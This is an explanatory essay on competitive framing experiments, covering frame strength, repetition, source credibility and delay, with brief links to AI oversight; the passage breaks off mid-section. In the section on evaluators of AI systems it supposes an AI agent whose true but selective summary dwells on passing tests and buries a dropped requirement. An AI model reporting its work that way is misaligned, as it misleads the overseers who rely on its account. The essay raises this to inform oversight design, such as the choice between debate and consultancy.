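# Competitive framing: what happens to framing effects when people hear rival frames, and what this implies for AI oversight

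## What is a framing effect, and why does it matter whether the other side is heard?

A framing effect is a change in people's position on an issue caused by which consideration a message stresses. In a common example, the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked survey respondents whether they would allow a hate group to hold a public rally. When the question opened by mentioning the importance of free speech, 85% said yes, compared with 45% when it opened by mentioning the risk of violence.

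The opening words are a frame, meaning a message that stresses one consideration about an issue. Both frames here are fair. A rally does involve speech, it may well end in fighting, and most people care about both, which is why a few words can sway so many of them. Much of politics is this sort of contest. Depending on who is talking, gun control is about the right to bear arms or public safety, and limits on campaign money are about free speech or corruption.

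The respondents behind the 85% and 45% figures each heard only one speaker, but in politics people usually get to hear more than one. Researchers who study competitive framing ask how much of a gap like this would remain if the same people heard both sides.

### Emphasis and wording

Researchers also use the word "framing" in a different sense. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 lives. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of the people who read this version, 72% chose the sure option. Another group read about the same two programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain. Under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds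 chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the gamble.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, calls this an equivalency framing effect, because the two descriptions are logically the same. The rally question produces an emphasis framing effect, in which each frame highlights a different consideration. The distinction affects how to judge people who switch. Preferring the sure option under one wording and the gamble under the other is inconsistent, but someone who comes to oppose the rally after thinking about violence may simply have decided that safety outweighs speech in this case.

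The difference between equivalency and emphasis frames also affects what "the other side" could be. The rival of an equivalency frame states the same fact in different words, so a reader who sees both learns only that they match. A rival emphasis frame gives the reader a further reason to consider. Most experiments on competition use emphasis frames, so from here on "frame" on its own means an emphasis frame.

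A consideration can influence people's answers even if nobody argues for it. Druckman recounts an old American survey that asked whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send back the news as they saw it. Only 36% of respondents agreed, but agreement rose to 73% among people who had first been asked whether a Communist country should let American reporters in. The earlier question made people think about even-handedness, which led many of them to agree.

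### An attitude as a weighted sum

Dennis Chong and James Druckman, the two political scientists who went on to run the best-known experiments on rival frames, set out a simple model of all this in a 2007 article for the *Annual Review of Political Science*. An attitude, in their model, is a sum over the considerations a person has in mind:

$$A = \sum_i v_i w_i$$

Here, $v_i$ is the person's evaluation of the thing on consideration $i$, such as how good or bad the rally looks from the standpoint of free speech. The weight of that consideration is $w_i$. The weights add up to 1, so one consideration can gain weight only if others lose some.

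Suppose a person weighs two considerations about the rally, each scored from −10 to +10 (the numbers are invented). The rally scores +6 on free speech and −4 on public safety. The person would allow it if the total is positive.

| | Weight on free speech | Weight on public safety | Attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No frame | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 − 2.0 = +1 |
| Free speech frame | 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.2 − 1.2 = +3 |
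| Public safety frame | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.8 − 2.8 = −1 |

The person allows the rally in the first two rows and refuses it in the last. Their view of the rally on each count stays the same throughout, so the change comes entirely from the weights.

With two considerations, the size of the shift is the change in weight times the distance between the two evaluations, here 0.2 × 10 = 2 points. So the people easiest to frame are those who evaluate one consideration positively and the other negatively. If both evaluations are about equally negative, moving weight from one to the other barely changes the total. Druckman describes work by Donald Kinder and Lynn Sanders on affirmative action in which something like this seems to have happened. White respondents opposed the policy whether the question presented it as an undeserved advantage or as reverse discrimination, but their opposition came from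 racial considerations under the first description and from a sense of threat to their own interests under the second.

Persuasion, in the older sense of changing what people believe, changes the evaluations rather than the weights. Suppose someone tells our person that the police expect armed counter-demonstrators. The person's evaluation on public safety drops from −4 to −8, the weights stay equal, and the attitude comes to 3 − 4 = −1, the same as under the public safety frame. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the survey answer alone whether a message framed the issue or persuaded the respondent of something new. They have to measure the weights separately.

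Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed participants one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, the American white supremacist group. One story treated the rally as a free speech matter, the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan, and a second experiment with a simulated electronic news service gave the same result. The frames also changed the importance participants gave to public order, which is the weight in the model.

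This is decent evidence that framing changes how much weight people give to a consideration. But framing and persuasion are still hard to separate in practice, because most real messages presumably do some of both. A news story about disorder is bound to carry some information about disorder, and the phrase about a risk of violence was probably new information to at least a few respondents in the rally survey.

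### How a consideration comes to count

The model does not specify where the weights come from. Chong and Druckman explain them in three steps. First, a consideration must be available, meaning that the person understands it and has it stored in memory. A frame that appeals to a right to free speech will not affect someone who has no notion of that right. Second, the consideration must be accessible, meaning that it comes to mind at the moment of judgment, either because the person uses it habitually or because someone has just mentioned it. Third, the person must find it applicable, meaning relevant to the matter at hand and strong enough to bear on it.

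For years many researchers assumed that framing works almost entirely through accessibility, meaning that people judge by whatever happens to be on their minds. If so, a politician or a newspaper could influence people's judgments by repeating a consideration until it came readily to mind. The public would have hardly any defence, and whoever talked most or last would have the advantage.

Support for this view came largely from laboratory psychology. In a classic experiment, Tory Higgins and colleagues had people memorise either flattering trait words such as "adventurous" or unflattering ones such as "reckless", and then, in what looked like an unrelated study, read about a man who had driven in a demolition derby. The memorised words influenced their opinion of him. Druckman points out that this isn't framing in the ordinary sense. A frame is presented openly, as part of someone's argument,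 whereas nobody in the experiment discussed an issue and the participants didn't know that the word list was relevant to their later judgment.

The Klan experiments provide more direct evidence against the accessibility view. Nelson and colleagues measured how accessible the concepts of free speech and public order were, and found that the frames changed participants' opinions but not the relative accessibility of the two concepts. Participants could apparently think of both ideas easily whichever story they watched, but the story changed how much they thought public order mattered. There is also evidence that people can reject a frame. In a study that Druckman summarises, Kimberly Gross gave participants a news article that blamed the 1992 Los Angeles riots on the individuals involved. Participants without racial prejudice rejected the frame, and their opinions on race and welfare ended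 up more liberal.

Checking whether a consideration applies takes effort, so people don't always do it. Chong and Druckman expect it from people who are motivated to think about the issue, and from nearly everyone when frames compete. Someone who hears only about the risk of violence can go along with that frame. If they also hear about free speech, they have two considerations in mind that recommend opposite answers, and the obvious way to choose is to ask which is the better reason. The prediction is that a weak frame may work when people hear it alone but do badly when they also hear a rival frame.

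An experiment by Druckman with student respondents offers a rough precedent. It used the disease problem, so it tested wording rather than emphasis, and the frame competed with a party label. The students relied much less on the wording when the options carried party labels. With the options labelled "Program A" and "Program B", 68% chose the sure option under the lives-saved wording and 24% under the deaths wording, a gap of 44 points. When the sure option carried the name of the respondent's own party and the gamble that of the opposing party, the figures were 74% and 59%, a gap of 15 points. With the party labels reversed, they were 29% and 18%, a gap of 11 points.

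This result calls for caution, because a party label tells people whom to follow, and they can follow a party as thoughtlessly as they follow a frame. Druckman concedes that the students may have swapped one kind of influence for another. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a framing effect found in isolation will stay the same size when people see the frame alongside other information.

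### Who hears what

Chong and Druckman sort the possible situations into a grid. One dimension is the balance of exposure. In one-sided exposure people hear frames from one side only, in dual exposure they hear both sides equally often, and in unequal exposure they hear both sides but one of them more often. The other dimension is strength. A strong frame is one that people in a separate pretest rate as an effective argument, and a weak frame is one that they rate as ineffective. (Researchers sometimes vary the credibility of the source instead.) For the rally, suppose that free speech and the risk of violence are both strong, and that the cost of sweeping the streets afterwards is weak:

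| Exposure | Both frames strong | One strong, one weak |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided | Free speech alone, or violence alone | Free speech alone, or street-sweeping alone |
| Dual | Free speech once, violence once | Free speech once, street-sweeping once |
| Unequal | Free speech twice, violence once | Free speech once, street-sweeping twice |

The bottom right cell is the interesting one for anybody who worries about propaganda, since the worse argument there gets more airtime.

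Most of the early studies belong in the top row of the grid, including the Klan experiments, in which each participant saw one story, and the comparison between 85% and 45%. Researchers started there because they first wanted to know whether framing happened at all, and the cleanest way to find out is to give two groups opposite frames and compare them. Filling in the rest of the grid takes many more groups, plus a pretest to establish which frames are strong. In 2001 Druckman listed competition as one of five possible limits on framing that researchers had begun to study, alongside people's predispositions, deliberation, political knowledge and the credibility of the source. Sniderman and Theriault were among the few who had tried dual exposure, and they argued that people who hear both sides fall back on their own values.

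A literature built on the top row describes situations in which people hear only one side. Such situations occur, but they don't represent an election campaign well.

### Compared with what?

A second reason to be careful with the early numbers is that researchers can measure a framing effect in two ways, which can give very different results. They can compare people who heard a frame with people who heard the opposite frame, or with a control group that got a neutral description of the issue and no frame.

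In the worked example above, the person's position was +3 after the free speech frame, −1 after the public safety frame and +1 after neither. The two framed positions differ by 4 points, but each is only 2 points from the unframed position. When two frames shift opinion equally in opposite directions, comparing them with each other doubles the apparent effect, because it adds the two shifts together.

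Comparing two frames only with each other also doesn't show how much each one moved opinion. The 40-point gap over the rally is consistent with very different accounts of how people think about hate groups. Perhaps 65% of people would allow the rally without any frame, and each frame moves opinion by 20 points in opposite directions. Or perhaps 80% would allow it without any frame, mentioning free speech adds 5 points, and mentioning violence takes away 35.

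Both comparisons are valid. The gap between two frames measures how much it matters which of two speakers people hear. The gap between a frame and the control group measures how far one speaker can move people from the views they would otherwise have held, which is usually the concern when people talk about manipulation.

*Evaluating framing effects* (Druckman, 2001) proposed a baseline that earlier work on the disease problem had not used, a group that reads the outcomes both as lives saved and as deaths. This makes sense for two wordings of a single fact, because the second wording adds no information. It does not work for emphasis frames, because whether people who hear both sides end up with the same opinions as people who hear neither is the question in dispute. The control group therefore has to hear no frame. Even that is imperfect, because adults who read a neutral paragraph about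 a hate rally will have met the free speech argument before and may think of it themselves.

### Evaluators of AI systems

The same question comes up in AI because developers train and check their systems largely through evaluators, human or machine, who score what a system produces. These evaluators often rely mainly on the system's own presentation of its work. For example, an AI agent may deliver software with a summary in which every line is true, but which dwells on the tests that passed and barely mentions a requirement the agent dropped. An evaluator who relies on that summary alone is in the top row of the grid. Some researchers would add a second AI system to argue the opposite case, an arrangement they call debate. The alternative, consultancy, gives the evaluator a single AI adviser that argues for one answer. The experiments on rival frames bear on that choice, but the tasks differ.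 A survey respondent who weighs speech against safety is deciding what matters most, and there may be no correct answer, while an evaluator usually has to find out whether the software works.

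## Which frame wins: the stronger, the more repeated or the one from a more credible source?

Chong and Druckman tested many of these combinations in two experiments, published in the *American Political Science Review* in 2007. In one, 869 people gave their opinion of a proposal to limit urban growth. In the other, 1,277 people said whether they would let a hate group hold a rally. Each experiment had a control group and 16 other groups, which differed in how many frames they read, how strong the frames were and which side the frames favoured.

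The experiment used seventeen groups because strength and repetition usually go together outside the laboratory. Campaigns repeat the arguments that work, and newspapers quote the lines that catch on. Someone who looks only at the winning argument in a real campaign can't tell whether repetition made it persuasive or whether people repeated it because it already was.

### The loudest frame or the strongest?

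One long-standing view of public opinion is that the loudest side wins. Its best-known source is John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. Zaller argued that most people don't carry finished opinions around with them. They pick up arguments from politicians and journalists, often without much scrutiny, and when an interviewer asks them a question they average over whatever comes to mind. If $F$ of the considerations in a person's mind favour a policy and $U$ count against it, the chance of a favourable answer is roughly

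$$P = \frac{F}{F + U}$$

In an invented example, a person starts with two considerations on each side, so $P$ is 0.5. They then read one new argument for the policy and two against it. Now $F$ is 3 and $U$ is 4, so $P$ falls to 0.43. The formula only counts arguments, so their quality makes no difference.

Zaller did allow for some resistance. People who follow politics closely can recognise and reject an argument that clashes with their values or party. But they do this mainly by noticing which side is making the argument, and people who pay little attention to politics often don't notice. He therefore expected the media to change opinion a great deal when all coverage supports one side, and much less when people hear both.

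Chong and Druckman expected a frame's strength to matter more than its repetition, because they thought competition makes people check whether a consideration applies. Repeating a consideration that seems irrelevant should then have little effect.

The two views often lead to the same prediction. If the stronger frame also gets more airtime, it should win on either view. Their predictions differ when the weaker frame gets more airtime, since it should then win if airtime matters more and lose if strength does.

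### Making a frame strong or weak

To test this, Chong and Druckman ran pretests to identify strong frames before the main experiments. From the ratings of the urban growth frames, they picked one strong and one weak frame on each side. The strong frame in favour of the proposal was that it would preserve open space, and the strong frame against it was its economic cost, since limits on building push up housing prices. The weak frame in favour was that compact development builds a sense of community. The weak frame against was that ordinary voters are not competent to decide such a complicated matter.

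The weak frames have some basis. Some town planners care a good deal about community, and growth regulations are complicated. But people in the pretest did not find these arguments compelling reasons to support or oppose the proposal.

In the rally experiment, the arguments on the two sides were free speech and public safety. Chong and Druckman varied a frame's strength by changing only its source, crediting the same text either to a newspaper that pretest participants rated as credible or to a school newspaper. This makes for a cleaner comparison, because any difference in effect must come from the newspaper's name. But "strong" then refers to a frame's content in the urban growth experiment and to its source in the rally experiment, and people could easily respond to one and not the other.

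### Urban growth

The figures below put support for the urban growth proposal on a range from 0 to 1, where a higher number means more support.

| What people read | Support |
|---|---|
| No frame | 0.57 |
| One strong frame in favour | 0.70 |
| Two strong frames in favour | 0.77 |
| A strong frame against | 0.40 |

One strong frame in favour raised support by 0.13, and the strong frame against lowered it by 0.17, so each contributed about half of the 0.30 gap in support between them.

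People who read only a weak frame, about the sense of community or the incompetence of voters, held roughly the same opinion as people who had read no argument at all. This result fits poorly with the view that the more repeated frame wins. These people heard only one side, and in Zaller's model one more argument in favour should raise support a little, even if it is a poor one.

Repeating a frame did increase support when the frame was strong. A second strong frame in favour raised support from 0.70 to 0.77, about half as much as the first had added. This fits an account of framing that Vincent Price and David Tewksbury proposed in the 1990s. They argued that a frame first has to persuade people that a consideration bears on the issue, and that repetition then keeps that consideration near the front of their minds. On this account, repeating a frame about voters' competence has no effect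 if people never accept that competence has anything to do with urban growth.

### Two weak frames against one strong frame

The two predictions differ most when people read a weak frame twice and an opposing strong frame once. The urban growth experiment had two such conditions, one for each direction. People gave their opinion on a seven-point scale, and the control group's mean was 4.35, slightly on the favourable side of the midpoint.

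People who read two weak frames against the proposal and one strong frame in favour should end up below 4.35 if the side with more frames wins, and above it if the side with the strongest frame wins. The predictions reverse for people who read two weak frames in favour and one strong frame against.

Opinion went with the strong frame in both cases. A two-to-one advantage in airtime did not rescue the weaker argument.

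Neither group's result is conclusive alone, because dividing 869 people among 17 conditions leaves only about 51 in each. Answers on scales like this typically have a standard deviation of around 1.5 points, so the difference between two groups of 51 has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.6 points, wide enough to hide a modest effect of repetition. The result is more convincing when considered with the one-sided conditions, where weak frames also didn't move opinion.

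Two-to-one is also a mild imbalance. A well-funded campaign may outspend its opponent by ten to one, but no participant in these experiments read a weak frame ten times.

Another reason not to dismiss repetition is that, in ordinary politics, it reaches people who missed the message before as well as those who already heard it. Zaller cared a great deal about reaching new people, since a message can only affect those who receive it. In Chong and Druckman's experiments, everyone received every frame in their condition, so they tested whether a person who hears both arguments goes with the more frequent one. Outside the experiments, a campaign that buys enough advertising may ensure that many people hear only one argument.

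### When a weak argument helps the other side

In one combination, a weak frame backfired. Among people who knew a lot about politics, support for the proposal was 0.70 with only the strong frame in favour, and 0.80 when a weak opposing frame appeared alongside it.

Chong and Druckman call this a contrast effect. The weak frame didn't backfire by itself, so the effect depended on the comparison. Plausibly, knowledgeable readers found one argument much better and took the weakness of the other as a sign that the opposition had little to say. The weak frame's claim that voters can't be trusted to decide may also have contributed by putting off well-informed readers.

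This suggests that making a bad argument can be worse for a campaign than saying nothing. The increase of 0.10 is larger than the 0.07 from a second strong frame in favour, but the comparison is loose because the contrast effect appeared only among knowledgeable participants.

The evidence for the backfire is too limited to support much, though. If about half the participants counted as knowledgeable, the effect comes from only about 25 people who read that pair of frames. With 17 conditions and a split by knowledge, the experiment also allowed many comparisons, any of which could look striking by chance. The finding that weak frames fail to persuade is more reliable because it recurs across conditions.

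### The name on the newspaper

Source credibility produced a different pattern. In the rally experiment, the control group's support for letting the rally go ahead was 0.41.

| Source of the frame | Free speech frame | Public safety frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credible newspaper | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| School newspaper | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Crediting the text to a school newspaper cut the gap between the frames exactly in half. People who read the free speech argument there still moved from 0.41 to 0.50, whereas a weak argument about urban growth had no effect.

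This makes sense if people respond to both the argument and the source. Readers can recognise free speech as a good reason to allow a rally even if they don't trust the school newspaper that mentions it. The argument that compact development builds community didn't have that kind of appeal on its own. A "weak" argument can therefore be one that people discount or one that they ignore.

The school newspaper was a weak source, but its frame still had some influence on people who read no rival frame. It had no effect on people who also read the opposing frame in a credible newspaper.

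In *On the Limits of Framing Effects: Who Can Frame?* (2001), Druckman tested whether a frame's effect depends on its source. He gave participants an article that framed a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of either free speech or public safety, and attributed it to either the *New York Times* or the *National Enquirer*, a celebrity gossip tabloid. In another version, about government help for the poor, the frame came from either Colin Powell, a retired general and one of the most respected figures in American public life at the time, or Jerry Springer, the host of a rowdy television talk show. Frames from the *Times* and Powell changed opinions, but those from the *Enquirer* and Springer did not. Druckman concluded that a frame works only if its source is credible, so politicians and journalists cannot frame an issue at will.

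The 2007 rally experiment supports only a weaker version of this claim, since frames from a school newspaper did have some effect when people read them without a rival frame. The results may differ because the sources lacked different kinds of credibility. A school newspaper lacks expertise, but readers have no particular reason to think it is lying, whereas a gossip tabloid has a reputation for making things up. People might reasonably give less weight to an amateur and ignore someone they consider dishonest, though neither experiment was designed to compare the two.

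*Investigating the Limits of Framing Effects*, a later conference paper on an online experiment around the 2013 German federal election, also reports that a more credible media source strengthens the framing effect. But the same source can be credible to one reader and not to another. Todd Hartman and Christopher Weber, in *Who said what*, ran two survey experiments that varied whether the source of a frame shared the respondent's ideology. A shared ideology made framing easier, while a mismatch prevented it. This held for both liberals and conservatives, and for both frames. Ideologues on either side were as quick to oppose a Klan rally on public safety grounds as to support it on free speech grounds.

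That last result suggests that people don't judge frames purely on their merits. A respondent who accepts free speech from one speaker and public safety from another is apparently following the speaker. The 2007 rally experiment is similar, because its strong and weak frames had identical wording but appeared in newspapers of different reputation. Preferring the version in the better newspaper isn't foolish, since a paper's reputation is evidence about whether its claims are true and complete. But a reader who does so has not found a flaw in the other argument. When a frame is strong because its source is credible, "the stronger frame wins" partly means that the more respected speaker wins.

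### Hearing the same frame again days later

Within a single session, a repeated frame might be merely tedious. In real life people meet it again after a gap, when they have half forgotten it, so repetition might do more over days than over minutes. Lecheler and de Vreese (2011), in *What a difference a day makes*, tested this with 1,324 people from a representative online panel. (The journal *Communication Research* published the study in 2013.)

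Lecheler and de Vreese studied opinions about Bulgaria and Romania, which had joined the European Union in 2007. Participants read a news article about investment in the two countries. It stressed either the opportunities or the risks for the EU, but otherwise contained the same information. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, the economic benefits of having the two countries in the EU market. The researchers contacted them again after 15 minutes, one day, one week or two weeks. Some then read a second article with the same frame, some read one with the opposing frame, and some read nothing new. No participant took part in more than one follow-up, which kept people from getting used to the questions.

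The issue suited the study because few people were talking about it. Only 6% of participants had come across relevant news between the two sessions, so the second article was usually their only reminder.

The table shows mean opinion after the first and second articles for people who read the same frame twice. If repetition strengthens a frame's effect, the means should rise in the opportunities column and fall in the risks column.

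| Time between articles | Opportunities, then opportunities | Risks, then risks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4.54 to 4.61 | 3.23 to 3.30 |
| One day | 4.31 to 4.52 | 3.06 to 2.83 |
| One week | 4.51 to 4.48 | 2.98 to 2.70 |
| Two weeks | 4.00 to 4.24 | 3.20 to 3.45 |

Five of the eight changes go in the expected direction and three in the opposite direction. Lecheler and de Vreese concluded that repetition does not systematically strengthen a framing effect. They had also expected repetition to work better after a short delay. The means do not support this either, because the changes look promising after one day but are close to zero after 15 minutes.

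If we pool the four delays and weight each group by its size, the people who read about opportunities were 1.24 points more favourable after one article than the people who read about risks. After the second article the gap was 1.41 points, an increase of about 0.17 points, or roughly a seventh. The groups had between 21 and 46 members, too few to detect a change of that size reliably. Repetition may have had a small effect here, but it clearly did not have a large one.

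This added effect is smaller than the one Chong and Druckman found for a second strong frame on urban growth, which added about half as much as the first. But the two studies differ in issue, country, delay and how they measured support, so the gap between a half and a seventh deserves little weight. In both, the first exposure produced most of the effect.

Lecheler and de Vreese also tested the effect of giving people the opposing article at the second session instead of repeating the first frame. People's opinions then often swung towards the article they had read last. The order and timing of rival frames raise separate questions from how often people hear each one.

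### Whom repetition helps

Chong and Druckman found that repeating a frame sometimes increased its effect on people who knew less about politics. This fits their account of how considerations come to influence opinions. Someone who rarely thinks about urban planning may need to hear about open space more than once before remembering the idea, while a better-informed person understands it the first time and only has to decide whether it matters. The finding also fits the contrast effect, which occurred among knowledgeable people, who seem to have compared the arguments most closely.

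The follow-up study on Bulgaria and Romania had the opposite result. Lecheler and de Vreese scored participants on five factual questions about politics and predicted that a repeated frame would have more effect on those who knew more, since they could connect it to other things they knew. Among people who read about opportunities twice with a day in between, opinion shifted by 0.28 points for the more knowledgeable and by 0.11 for the less knowledgeable. In regressions, they found a relationship between knowledge and opinion change at every delay except two weeks for the opportunity frame, but only after one day for the risk frame.

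The outcome in these regressions is the size of the change in opinion, regardless of direction. A knowledgeable person who reads about opportunities twice and becomes less favourable counts the same as one who becomes more favourable. The regressions therefore show that repetition went with larger changes among knowledgeable people, but not that it pushed them further towards the frame. The tests were also one-tailed, which makes it easier for a result in the predicted direction to count as significant.

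Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether knowledge makes people more or less susceptible to framing. People who know little have fewer counter-arguments, which should make them easier to sway. But they may also lack the considerations that a frame appeals to, which would weaken its effect. Kinder and Sanders, among others, found stronger effects among less informed people, while work by Nelson and colleagues, among others, supports the opposite view. Knowledgeable people also tend to have firm opinions, which are hard to change.

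Perhaps we should expect knowledge to make people more receptive to a frame when they find its argument good, because they grasp it quickly, and more dismissive when they find it poor. The urban growth experiment is consistent with this, but testing it properly would take a study with many more people per condition.

### Does "strong" just mean "it worked"?

If a "strong" frame means one that moves opinion, the claim that strong frames win is true by definition, and no experiment could contradict it.

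Persuasion researchers have made this complaint before. O'Keefe (2003) argued that they should define kinds of message by intrinsic features, which anyone can find in the message itself, rather than by effects. For example, if a "frightening" health leaflet means one that frightens readers, the finding that frightening leaflets cause fear is empty. Researchers could instead define it as a leaflet with photographs of diseased lungs and test whether it causes fear. The result would help a designer decide what to put in the next leaflet.

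Chong and Druckman answer that they took their ratings from separate pretests with different participants. Pretest participants rated how effective an argument was, while participants in the main experiments said what they thought of the proposal. The highly rated frames could therefore have failed to change opinions, and the low-rated ones could have succeeded.

The prediction could have turned out false, so the reasoning is not strictly circular. But the prediction's success is limited evidence for the ratings, because there were only four frames on urban growth. If the ratings had been worthless and two of the four frames had happened to move opinion, there would still have been a one in six chance that those two were the ones with the high ratings.

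Evidence from other fields suggests that such ratings are informative but imperfect. James Dillard and colleagues, in *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, combined 40 estimates of the correlation between people's ratings of a message and their attitudes afterwards. They found an average of 0.41 after correcting for measurement noise. They took this as support for using ratings to choose between messages before a campaign.

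O'Keefe disagreed in *Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019), arguing that a correlation across individuals does not show which message is better. In an invented example, three people read message A and three others read message B. Each person rates the message they read, then reports how far it changed their opinion.

| Message | Ratings | Change in opinion | Average rating | Average change |
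|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4 | 5 | 2 |
| B | 2, 4, 6 | 1, 3, 5 | 4 | 3 |

Rating and change are very highly correlated across all six people (0.83), and within each message, the people who rated it more highly also changed their minds more. But message A has the higher average rating even though message B has the larger effect, so a campaign that chose by pretest rating would have picked the less effective message.

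So a correlation of 0.41 does little to vindicate the pretests on urban growth. The relevant test is whether frames with higher average ratings have larger average effects. Chong and Druckman's own results are the right kind of evidence for this because they compared frames with frames, though they didn't have many to compare. The rally experiment is also less exposed to O'Keefe's earlier criticism, because anyone can read a newspaper's name on the page, even if its credibility depends on the reader.

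People may also be rating something other than whether an argument is sound. Someone who dislikes high housing costs may call the economic argument effective simply because they agree with it, and others might be guessing what would persuade their neighbours. A frame could therefore be rated strong in a pretest while resting on a false claim or a misleading comparison. In the urban growth experiment, "the strongest frame wins" means that the argument people generally find effective wins, which may not be the best-supported one.

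An explanation in O'Keefe's terms would identify which features of the open space and housing price arguments move people. The 2007 experiments can't show this, because the strong and weak frames differed in several ways at once. A home buyer can picture a more expensive house more easily than a sense of community. Housing costs also affect people's own finances, and they are a consequence of the proposal itself, unlike the competence of voters. Any of these differences could be the reason. The problem is common. *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm* (McLeod, Choung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed framing experiments and found that 74% of those in political communication treated the frame as a property of the whole message. It recommends looking separately at the words, the assertions, the arguments and the overall story, any of which can carry a frame.

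Until somebody works this out, the theory can explain the result of a contest between two frames only with a new pretest for each issue, and probably for each audience. A review by Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) still lists why some messages are effective and others aren't as one of the main questions about framing.

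## What if the rival frame arrives later?

In the 2007 experiments, people read all their frames in a single sitting. When the two sides' frames were equally strong, average opinion ended up close to the control group's, which researchers call cancellation. In real campaigns, one side may advertise for weeks before the other replies, so someone who reads the case for a law in March may not see the case against it until April.

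Delay can upset cancellation in two ways. The effect of the first frame may fade before the second arrives, or the first frame may leave people with an opinion firm enough to resist the second. A simple sum separates the two:

$$A_{\text{final}} = A_0 + d\,e_1 + r\,e_2$$

$A_0$ is the opinion a person would hold without any frame, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the shifts that each frame would produce on its own. $d$ is the share of the first shift that remains at the end, and $r$ is the share of the second that takes effect. Suppose the first frame raises support by 1 point and the second lowers it by 1 point. If $d$ and $r$ are equal, the shifts cancel. If half of the first shift has faded and the second frame has its full effect ($d = 0.5$, $r = 1$), the person ends up half a point below where they started. If the first shift remains intact and the second frame has only half its effect ($d =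 1$, $r = 0.5$), they end up half a point above.

Experiments on framing have produced both recency effects, in which the last message has the advantage, and primacy effects, in which the first does.

### The Patriot Act, ten days apart

Chong and Druckman's *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010) reports two experiments on delay. The first asked 1,302 people about the Patriot Act, the American law that expanded the government's surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The frame in favour of the law stressed the threat of terrorism, and the frame against it stressed civil liberties. Participants gave their opinions in two waves about ten days apart, on a seven-point scale where higher numbers mean more support.

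In the first wave, support averaged 4.45 in the control group, 5.28 among people who read only the terrorism frame, and 3.83 among those who read only the civil liberties frame. People who read both frames together averaged 4.32, so the frames cancelled each other out on this new issue too. By the second wave, the effects of both single frames had faded.

If framing effects fade, the side that speaks last may have the advantage, depending on how people form their opinions. In 1986 the psychologists Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park distinguished two ways of forming a judgment. In online processing, people form a judgment while they read and adjust it as new information comes in. They can report the judgment later even if they have forgotten the reasons for it, just as people can remember liking a film after forgetting its plot. In memory-based processing, people form a judgment only when someone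 asks for one, using whatever they remember. Zaller's account of survey answers is memory-based.

Delay should affect the two kinds of reader differently. An early argument can influence a memory-based reader only if they still remember it, which favours the later frame. An online reader forms an opinion as they read the early argument and can keep that opinion after forgetting the argument. They then judge the later frame in light of that opinion.

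Chong and Druckman used different reading tasks to induce each kind of processing. They asked some participants to rate how "dynamic" each statement was, meaning how much it used action-oriented words. That task takes attention but doesn't require forming an opinion of the law. They asked others how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the Patriot Act, which requires a judgment on the spot. A third group read the statements without a special task.

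The table shows opinion in the second wave among people who read one frame in each wave. The control group's mean was now 4.38.

| Type of processing | Terrorism first, civil liberties later | Civil liberties first, terrorism later |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-based | 3.94 | 4.84 |
| Online | 4.84 | 3.95 |

Memory-based readers followed the frame they had just read, while online readers stuck with the one they had read ten days earlier. In both groups, the order of the same two arguments made a difference of about 0.9 points.

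Participants without a special task fell in between and, as a group, gave the two frames roughly equal weight. The frames seem to have cancelled out across a ten-day gap, which could have happened in two ways. Each person might have weighed the two arguments evenly, or some might have read like the online group and others like the memory-based group, with the two kinds of error offsetting each other in the average. We can't tell which happened from the group average, because an even mixture of the two rows above would average about 4.4 in either order, almost exactly the control mean.

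The online task may also exaggerate primacy. It made people report, for each statement, which way their opinion was moving, and people who have recorded a position often try to stay consistent with it. Most newspaper readers never record their opinions as they read. The task is closer to what an evaluator does when scoring work item by item, which is one reason speaking order could matter when two AI systems debate.

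### Urban growth, three weeks apart

The second experiment, with 749 people, again used the proposal to limit urban growth and left three weeks between frames. This time the later strong frame dominated. People who read about open space first and housing costs second averaged 3.33, compared with 4.63 in the control group.

That is a drop of 1.30 points. In the 2007 experiment, the frame about costs lowered support by the equivalent of about 1 point when people read it alone. The comparison is rough because the samples were different, but there is no sign that reading about open space three weeks earlier protected anyone against the later argument. In the sum above, $d$ was close to zero.

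Chong and Druckman suggest that recency was much stronger here than among ordinary readers in the first experiment because the delay was longer and the issue was less familiar. The first frame had three weeks to fade instead of ten days. The Patriot Act had also been a national controversy for years, so many participants probably had an opinion of it before the experiment, while few people have settled views on growth limits. An existing opinion gives people something to connect the first argument to and helps them resist the second. Both explanations are plausible, but the issue and the delay changed together, so these two experiments can't show how much each contributed.

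The result was different when the later frame was weak. If people read a strong frame first and a weak opposing frame three weeks later, the strong frame's effect survived. This seems odd, because the effect would probably have faded if they had read nothing more. Perhaps the weak frame reminded them of the issue, and so of the strong argument they had read earlier. In the contrast effect from 2007, a weak reply also left its own side worse off than silence would have. The harm there came from an unflattering comparison, while here it would come from reminding people of the stronger argument.

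How quickly framing effects fade in general is less clear than these two experiments suggest. *How long do news framing effects last?* (2016), a systematic review of studies that followed people over time, found that most of them reported effects lasting beyond the first exposure, and that durability depends heavily on whether people meet competing frames. The review need not contradict Chong and Druckman, because an effect can shrink substantially and still be detectable. But it suggests that the complete loss of an early frame's influence is closer to an extreme result than a typical one. The urban growth experiment combined a long delay with a strong rival argument, both of which would weaken the first frame's effect.

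### When to reply

A counterframe is a frame that opposes one that has already moved opinion. Whoever sends it has to decide how soon and how often to reply. Chong and Druckman studied this in *Counterframing Effects* (2013), a three-wave experiment in which they analysed the answers of 794 people. In one schedule, the counterframe appeared only after a delay, while in another it appeared early and was then repeated.

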